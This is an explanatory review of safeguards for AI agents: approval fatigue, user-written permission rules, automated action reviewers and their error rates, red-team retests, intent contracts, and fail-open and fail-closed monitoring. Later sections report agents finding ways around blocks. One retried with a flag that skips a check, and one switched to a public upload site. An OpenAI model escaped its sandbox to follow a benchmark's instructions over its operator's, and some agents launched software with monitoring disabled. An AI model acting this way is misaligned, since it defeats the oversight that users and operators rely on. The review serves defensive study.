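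Anthropic measured attention directly by showing people a dangerous request and seeing what they did. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

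The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89.0% of the same commands (937), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having a tester check everything it allowed would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster from the start.

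The 13.6% may not apply to people at work. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. An engineer looking at a command that would erase their own database has more reason to read it and knows what the database is for. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but perhaps about the coding rather than the prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether everyone notices about one in seven or a careful minority notices nearly all of them and the rest notice none. The difference matters to a company choosing who should approve changes to its live systems.

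Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the default. Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

An independent study gives some support to the low figure for people, though it measured something slightly different. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. People noticed 8.6% of the attacks when they got only a warning at the start, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work if the agent's output was suspicious. People with technical expertise did no better than the others. Some participants said they had been concentrating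 on the task.

The study's weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, at least for someone approving routine prompts during other work. How well a careful engineer would do on a single important request is still unknown.

### How fatigue changes the permissions

Most harnesses let users skip approval prompts, so a tired user can do more damage than approving one bad command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off entirely.

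Some standing rules are sensible. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter removes a pointless question. But 43% of users had a rule that allowed an interpreter, such as Python, to run anything, and another 5% allowed every shell command, which is hardly any broader. (Anthropic's wording leaves open whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

An approval prompt can lead a user to grant more access than the task needs. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a long shell command and included an option not to be asked again about the editing command it used. A user who chose that option to save time would also have given Codex permission to edit other files. Wang, Li and Tian point out that such choices only widen an agent's access, because nothing narrows it again when the task ends.

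Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without approval prompts. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports can't show how risky it is to let an agent act without these prompts, because people don't report the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's figures also don't show that fatigue caused the rules, since some users may have preferred speed from the beginning.

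If attention does run out, asking more often can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. A reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, then gets worse after *C* requests. After *n* requests, the chance of catching the next dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, for example, the chance falls to its minimum of 20% after 65 requests. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions that a language model had scored for risk. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. That share fell to 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

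This follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but they began at about 17% rather than 100%, so the model's percentages are not predictions. Each question about a harmless action uses up some of the attention needed for a dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent ask many questions. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven runtimes for a limit on the number of requests within a run, and none had one.

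### Letting users write the rules

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. The clerk could tell the office agent never to delete shared files and always to ask before sending money, and the harness would apply those rules each time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control. Rules written in plain language might reduce prompts while still letting users see and control how actions are approved.

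In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overeager actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

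One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. Members of the third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Prompts per person | Overeager actions blocked | Overeager actions approved, when asked | Average time spent on permissions |
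|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Automated review, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. The difference between them and the people who approved every action was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the difference between them and the people who used automated review was not. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was not statistically significant once the time spent writing the rules was included.

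The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they were still prompted about each action those rules covered, and they usually approved it. Of the 148 overeager actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overeager actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and someone who might later want help with a bank statement has a good reason to choose "ask".

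It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more than people without them. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan's data can't show this. People with rules also saw only the prompts that their own rules produced.

In the second row, the automated reviewer sent all seven overeager actions to the person, so people made those decisions and the row does not test how well the reviewer blocks actions. The two groups without rules differed mostly in how many harmless requests they also had to answer, and eight fewer prompts brought no improvement in this short session.

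The experiment has other limits. No real money or data was at risk, each session took about 11 minutes, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the rules group instead of at random. The result was similar when those participants were excluded. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and a real traveller might want the call.

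An approval prompt can turn an action the agent proposed into the user's decision. Once a person approves the lounge pass, for example, buying it is authorised, even though nobody asked for it. In 24 of 56 cases, participants in the rules group approved an overeager action that they had said, before the simulated day began, the agent should never take. The rules group felt as much in control as the other groups did.

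### Decisions worth a person's attention

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people have to stay involved because an agent needs some information that only the user has, such as which drafts the clerk has finished with. The evidence on fatigue suggests that the agent should still ask the clerk about the drafts, but not about every file it wants to open.

Reversible actions usually don't need approval beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them at the end. It interrupts the user only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. However,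 the user would have to spot the harm in that final review, and the method doesn't cover actions that take effect outside the file system, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.

Checking only at the end can also waste work when an early mistake spoils everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model of how long people take to find and repair errors to choose when to ask for confirmation during a task. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured convenience and speed, so it doesn't show that people caught more dangerous actions.

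A prompt before an irreversible action may be the last chance to stop it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Despite its testers' results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. No study has yet measured how well people handle approval requests when the requests are rare and they would bear the consequences themselves, so this advice is based more on judgement than on data.

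The office agent's harness could follow the same approach. It already pays known suppliers small sums without asking, and it could move old drafts to a recycle bin the same way. It would then interrupt the clerk perhaps once a week, for instance when an invoice gives a new account number for Harlow Print. The prompt should show the old and new numbers, the email containing the new one, and the amount, so the clerk could call Harlow Print before answering. If the clerk approves, the harness should pay only that amount, and only to the new account.

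## Automated review of actions before they run

If the clerk won't read every approval prompt carefully, an automated reviewer can judge the actions instead. In the comparison with 1,053 paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Its error rate depends heavily on which actions it judges. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic published its design and error rates in March 2026 and outside researchers have since tested it.

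### Two stages of review

Auto mode lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine, go to the reviewer. A user's standing rules can also let an action skip review, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.

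The reviewer begins with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds time and cost only to the few that don't.

Both stages apply a written policy with more than twenty default block rules. These cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on code or services the agent has no basis to trust, or affect other people's work. The reviewer must judge an action by its real effect. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer examines what the script does. By default the reviewer trusts only the current project's code repository, but a company can add its own servers and services.

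If the office agent's harness worked this way, the agent could search the mail and open the invoice without review. Its request to delete nine drafts would go to the fast filter, which would probably flag a permanent deletion. The slower check would then determine whether "clear out the old drafts" covers those nine files.

### What the reviewer sees

In the March design, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent trying to finish a task might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a reviewer that read this might believe it.

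It removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions, and the reviewer can often judge an action without the results. For example, sending a file of passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's request regardless of what the agent read beforehand.

In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

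The main drawback of this design is that the reviewer cannot check where the agent got the target of an action. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. In the clerk's case, the reviewer would receive the nine file names in the delete call, but not the folder listing that showed when anyone last opened each file.

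Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the information it lacked. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and reports the result to the reviewer. The reviewer blocks some other commands when information is missing. For example, if the agent tries to force the deletion of a whole folder whose name appeared only in earlier output, the reviewer blocks the command until the user or the agent spells out the exact path.

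Auto-review, the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex, works differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. A reviewer like this could look in the Drafts folder before deciding whether to allow the deletion, but text planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer.

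Auto-review also examines fewer actions, because it runs only when Codex requests an action that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review, and the reviewer denied seven of the other 720.

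Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, but its examples came from real sessions, so the two rates don't show which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees, and they report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands.

### Error rates and base rates

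Anthropic measured the reviewer's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. One set of dangerous actions contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and the other contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

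| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. The 17% represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could be higher still for overeager actions in general, since the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

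Suppose 10,000 actions reach the reviewer and 20 of them are dangerous. With a false negative rate of 17%, the reviewer blocks about 17 of the 20 and lets three run. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 40. Only 17 of its 57 blocks, or about 29%, therefore stop a dangerous action. The fast filter alone would have let through only one dangerous action but blocked about 850 harmless ones.

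The share of blocks that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are in the first place. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

correct share of blocks = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*].

If 200 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, 81% of blocks would be correct. If only two were dangerous, 4% of blocks would be correct. So for a user whose agent rarely does anything dangerous, nearly every block will be a false alarm, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

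The number of dangerous actions that run also depends on how many the agent proposes. In the example, cutting the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes from 20 to 10 would reduce the damage as much as halving the reviewer's false negative rate.

Anthropic said that whether the 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. A reviewer that stops five in six overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who has turned off permission checks, but it may be a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action.

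### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

When Anthropic examined the actions its reviewer had missed, it found that in most cases the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

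A reviewer could make the same mistake with the clerk's drafts. It may identify permanent deletion as dangerous but allow the command because the clerk asked for a clear-out, even though the clerk never agreed to delete files that the whole office shares. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

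The current rules define consent more precisely. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic divides the block rules into soft and hard ones. A soft rule does not block an action if the user's message specifically describes that action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The reviewer still has to apply this distinction correctly, and Anthropic has not published a new error rate for the 52 cases.

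A hard rule applies even when the user asks for the action. The main one forbids sending code or secrets to outside parties, and users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Hard rules remove the risk that the reviewer will misjudge consent, but they also stop users who have a good reason for the action.

Users can also set limits as they work. If the clerk types "don't delete anything until I've checked", the reviewer should block deletions until the clerk withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer finds such instructions by rereading the conversation, so an instruction can be lost when the harness replaces older messages with a summary. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces without consulting the reviewer.

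### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which objects the user had authorised the agent to change. The agent had to leave alone similar objects nearby, such as someone else's job for the same ticket.

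Given the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Of these, 142 were judged unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions run, a false negative rate of 81.0%.

Many of these actions never reached the reviewer. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, and the agent often edited those records directly when the usual command was not available. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to avoid review. Anthropic exempts edits to project files from review because people can check and reverse them later. That is a good reason to exempt source code, but a weaker one for a file that controls running jobs. A team with such files in its project can add a rule requiring Claude Code to ask before changing them.

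Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did examine, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%). Unlike the agents in UnderSpecBench, it was more cautious when the stakes were higher, though not very selectively. On tasks involving a live or shared system, auto mode missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% on tasks involving a low-impact one, but it also blocked 34.8% of harmless actions, compared with 9.2%.

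These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because a false negative rate depends on the set of dangerous actions tested, and the two sets were very different. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and each had seemed wrong to someone. In AmPermBench, an unsafe command could differ from a safe one only in the name of its target. To catch it, the reviewer would need to know whose job the command targeted, and that information was often in the tool results that Anthropic had removed.

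The 81.0% also includes edits that auto mode exempts by design, whereas the 17% measures the reviewer's own decisions. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the overall false negative rate would have been 64%.

A company can't use either figure to predict how often auto mode will fail in its own work. The 17% figure is probably closer for employees who make fairly clear requests about their own projects. Someone who often asks an agent to tidy up resources shared with colleagues should expect a higher rate. The agent completed 32.8% of the AmPermBench tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference that could be due to chance because each prompt was run only once. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April, and it now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

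### The Apollo retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the reviewer blocked them. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and examples of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer.

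Anthropic explained in August 2026 that most of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more information. The reviewer can now check whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there. The same upload may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, and the command alone may not show which it is.

Apollo then retested the reviewer, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those shared with Anthropic, the false negative rate fell from 12% to 7%.

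The result on unseen attacks is the better evidence, because Anthropic could not have adjusted the reviewer to fit them. But Anthropic published these figures without the number of attacks, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agents would do unprompted. The retest is also weak evidence about vague requests, because knowing that a repository is public helps a reviewer recognise a leak but not decide which drafts the clerk wanted to delete.

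Apollo Research says developers of automated reviewers face difficult questions, including what counts as a user's authorisation and how much context a reviewer should see. Extra context helps the reviewer decide, but it also costs more and can expose it to planted text.

### The same operation with and without permission

Counting blocked actions does not show whether a reviewer can tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, because a reviewer that blocks every refund will also stop all the unauthorised refunds. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in October 2026 by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence about who had approved it. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it.

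The study used 50 scenarios, each with two versions in which the operation was authorised and two in which it was not. Three security experts labelled all 200 versions. A reviewer that always gave the same answer would therefore be right half the time.

The researchers tested eight reviewers on 160 of these versions. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, made no mistakes. Nvidia's Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 unauthorised operations, and Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72. A refund contains nothing offensive whether or not anyone approved it, so a harmful-content filter has little basis for detecting an unauthorised one.

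The two perfect scores suggest that a model can judge consent well when it has all the evidence. The task is harder for Auto mode's reviewer, because users rarely state their permission so completely and the reviewer cannot see much of the environment. Jing and colleagues did not test Anthropic's reviewer or Auto-review, so the comparison is indirect.

Some apparent caution came from faulty output. In one set-up, the reviewer had to give its decision, reasons and evidence in a fixed format. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, often got the format wrong, and the software blocked any operation without a readable decision. In one run, all 80 unauthorised operations were blocked, 58 of them because the answer was unreadable, but only 10 of the 80 authorised operations went ahead. When the software forced the model to use the correct format, the model still allowed no unauthorised operations, and 71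 of the authorised ones went ahead.

Adding a second reviewer can prevent many wrong approvals, but it can also block many authorised requests for little benefit. On 1,215 further requests, taken from public examples for two access-control systems, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 261. Adding Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer removed 260 of those errors and blocked only eight more authorised requests. But when gpt-oss-safeguard checked Qwen3.5-27B's approvals, it corrected the only wrong one and rejected 171 authorised requests.

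### Intent contracts

A reviewer can accept or refuse a command but can't change it. Suppose the office agent reads a note suggesting that someone should empty the archive too, and writes one command that deletes both the drafts and the contents of the archive. If the reviewer refuses, the drafts remain until the agent submits a narrower command.

In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the tools away from the agent that plans the work. For each step, the planner submits a short "contract" that states the goal, quotes the user's exact words and limits the scope. Ordinary code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. A smaller, trusted model then decides how much of the goal the user authorised and writes the tool call. "Trusted" means the researchers assume the model is trying to follow the user, though it can still make mistakes. For the office agent, this model could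 write a call that deletes the drafts and leaves the archive alone.

The researchers tested this by adding an extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, so that the planner tried to do work nobody had asked for. The agent completed the user's real task in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, and in 16 of 30 with a reviewer that saw the planner's command, goal and quotation. Neither system carried out the extra work.

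Contracts also leave a clearer record. In the main test, the planner's contract for each step listed every object the system changed in that step, so a reviewer could later find the mistakes by comparing each contract with the user's words.

But they did not prevent the mistakes. Wang and colleagues used 96 prompts from AmPermBench. The prompts refer to systems by invented names, such as "workbench lane", that appear nowhere in the test environment. In many runs the agent stopped to ask what the name meant, so part of the benchmark's difficulty is artificial. Wang and colleagues added a sentence explaining the name and reran the prompts, with the results below. The "blind" reviewer, like the one in auto mode, was given the user's words and the command but not the planner's stated goal.

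| Set-up | Runs that changed anything | Runs that changed a wrong object | Runs completed safely | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, no reviewer | 35 of 96 | 14 | 21 | 25 s |
| Blind reviewer | 58 of 96 | 25 | 32 | 74 s |
| Reviewer that also sees the goal | 37 of 96 | 18 | 19 | 105 s |
| Intent contracts | 64 of 96 | 29 | 35 | 210 s |

In every set-up, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong object. Contracts did no better than the blind reviewer on this measure and took almost three times as long. Showing the reviewer the planner's goal mainly made it refuse more often. The planner working alone changed the fewest wrong objects because it acted least often. The tests covered one pair of models and no deceptive planner, so they do not show how contracts would perform against an agent under an attacker's control.

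All the wrong changes came from requests that covered a range of objects, such as a user's old jobs for a series of tickets. When the request gave an exact name or a single ticket, no setup changed the wrong object. The planner had already chosen the objects when it wrote the contract, and the trusted model couldn't check that choice because it had no access to the environment. Telling the trusted model to decline when unsure made no difference, because a contract with a genuine quotation and a precise list of jobs gave it no reason to decline.

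The office agent could likewise accurately quote "clear out the old drafts" and list nine files the clerk still needs. A reviewer with read-only access to the folder might notice that a colleague had edited one of them yesterday, but not that the clerk needed the other eight.

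## What happens when a safeguard blocks, fails or is missing

A safeguard that blocks an action also affects what the agent does next. If the automated reviewer refuses to let the office agent delete the nine drafts, the harness adds the refusal to the model's context as text and the loop continues. The agent might then ask the clerk which files to delete, move the drafts to a recycle bin, or look for another command that removes them.

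Safeguards can also break. If the reviewer's server does not respond, the harness must either run the deletion unchecked or hold it, which may leave a job half done. Other safeguards examine an action only after it has run, so they can raise an alert and perhaps prevent the next action, but they cannot prevent the deletion.

### Looking for another route

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent was deploying a new version of some software when a pre-deployment check failed. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode blocks this kind of retry because the deployment could affect shared systems. The agent treated the failed check as an obstacle, although it may have been a sign that something was wrong with the new version.

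An ordinary fault, like a refusal, can lead an agent to try another route. At Anthropic, an agent tried to share a report through an internal upload, which failed although no rule had blocked it. The agent then turned to a public code-sharing site, which would have made the report available to far more people. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do next.

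More persistent models make this problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. It followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. The sandbox had looked adequate because earlier models had given up at that step.

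### Deny and continue

When a safeguard blocks an action, Claude Code uses a method that Anthropic calls "deny and continue". The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry. If the harness ended the session at the first refusal instead, every false alarm would stop a long job.

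After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the process.

These limits restrict how often an agent can try, but they can't guarantee that every attempt fails. If every attempt had a 17% chance of getting through, the reviewer's miss rate for overeager actions in March, and the attempts were independent, an agent that made three would succeed at least once with probability

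1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

For twenty attempts over a session, the figure would be about 98%. The real chances are probably lower when an agent repeats nearly the same command, because the reviewer will often refuse it again for the same reason. They may be closer to these figures when the agent tries a different method each time.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger the limits. At the measured false positive rate of 0.4%, twenty wrongful refusals would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. A run of three could happen if the reviewer misunderstood something the whole task depended on, such as whether a server belongs to the company, but then the user would need to step in anyway.

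Refusals are fairly common. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and Anthropic's August post included at least one. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure does not measure how many refusals were correct.

### Working under enforced limits

An agent's response to a block also affects how much useful work it completes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Each combination attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three security policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and unrestricted network access, and the second removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to a fixed list of sites and made most of the file system read-only.

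The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when a command failed with an ordinary error message.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. The table shows how runs ended on the other 82.

| Outcome | Open policy | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
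| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents hardly ever responded to the limits by stopping early. Most of the extra failures came from agents running out of time, and most of the rest came from solutions that didn't work. But "stopped early" covers only failed runs that were unusually short for their task. An agent that tried for a while and then reported that it was blocked would be counted as having a wrong solution, so the table may understate how often agents gave up sensibly.

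Across all 89 tasks, the strictest policy reduced Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 percentage points, the smallest drop of any agent tested, but raised its average cost per task by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the open and strictest policies. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when it couldn't download the finished version. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%.

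Compiling a tool from source is a reasonable response to a blocked download, and the policy allowed it. Similar persistence led the agent at Anthropic to try a public website. The study measured how much the limits reduced completed work and increased spending, but did not test how well they would stop an attack. It also did not compare these agents with ones that knew the rules in advance, which might have spent less time discovering them.

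A company can partly predict which tasks its restrictions will disrupt. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before restricting the office agent, the company could check whether the usual way of paying an invoice still works under the new rules.

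### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open if actions run unchecked when it breaks, and fails closed if they stop. Suppose the office agent's reviewer is unavailable for ten minutes. Failing open would allow a deletion that the reviewer would have refused, while failing closed would make the clerk wait ten minutes even for harmless work.

A failure of the first kind is harder to notice because the agent keeps working normally. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The software could still run, so an engineer who checked only its output might have seen nothing wrong.

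When one safeguard is missing, the remaining ones may give a false sense of security. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a design in which one component plans actions, another checks them against a policy, a third runs them, and an auditor later reviews the record. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent ran commands directly and 7.7% with the full design. With the policy check still in place but without the operating system's sandbox, the rate was 30.8%. If the sandbox failed to start and the harness continued without it, attacks would succeed about four times as often as with the full design.

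The test software that Davidovich and colleagues used avoids this by failing closed. Before each run, it attempts actions that the policy forbids. If any attempt succeeds, it discards the run and starts again in a new environment. An office harness could do the same each morning by attempting a payment to an unlisted test account and refusing to start the agent unless the bank rejects the payment.

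Failing closed can leave a job half done. Suppose the office agent pays Harlow Print £480 and the reviewer becomes unavailable before the agent can mark the invoice as paid. The harness holds that update, so the money has gone but the accounts still show a debt. If a new session starts from the accounts, the agent may pay again, and the payment rule will allow it because the supplier and amount are acceptable. The harness could prevent this by checking for an earlier payment with the same invoice number before it allows a new one.

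Whether to continue without the reviewer depends on the action. The company might let mail searches continue, since they change nothing, but hold every payment and deletion. For payments, the harness should also record which steps have finished, so that the clerk or a later session can resume from the right place.

### Alerts after the action

Checking every action before it runs delays the agent. Asynchronous monitoring avoids this delay by reviewing actions while the agent continues. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making a destructive change. The system can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but the action may have already finished, and stopping the conversation does not undo it.

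An alert that OpenAI has paused a request means that OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI warns that the alert does not confirm that execution stopped. The developer's own software runs the tool calls, so a deletion already under way on a file server can continue after OpenAI's servers refuse further requests from the model. The developer has to stop sending actions and check the server.

Coverage also depends on how the developer connects to the model. OpenAI monitors some requests and can stop them automatically. For others, it can send an alert but does not stop the conversation. This system does not cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. A developer who assumes that alerts also stop the agent has a safeguard that fails open, because the agent can continue after an alert is sent.

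Software, like an agent, can treat a block as a fault. Many programs automatically retry a request that returns an error, which could restart the work the monitor stopped. OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically and to show the error to the person responsible for the task, who then compares what the agent did with what they wanted. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so even a false alarm can leave work unfinished.

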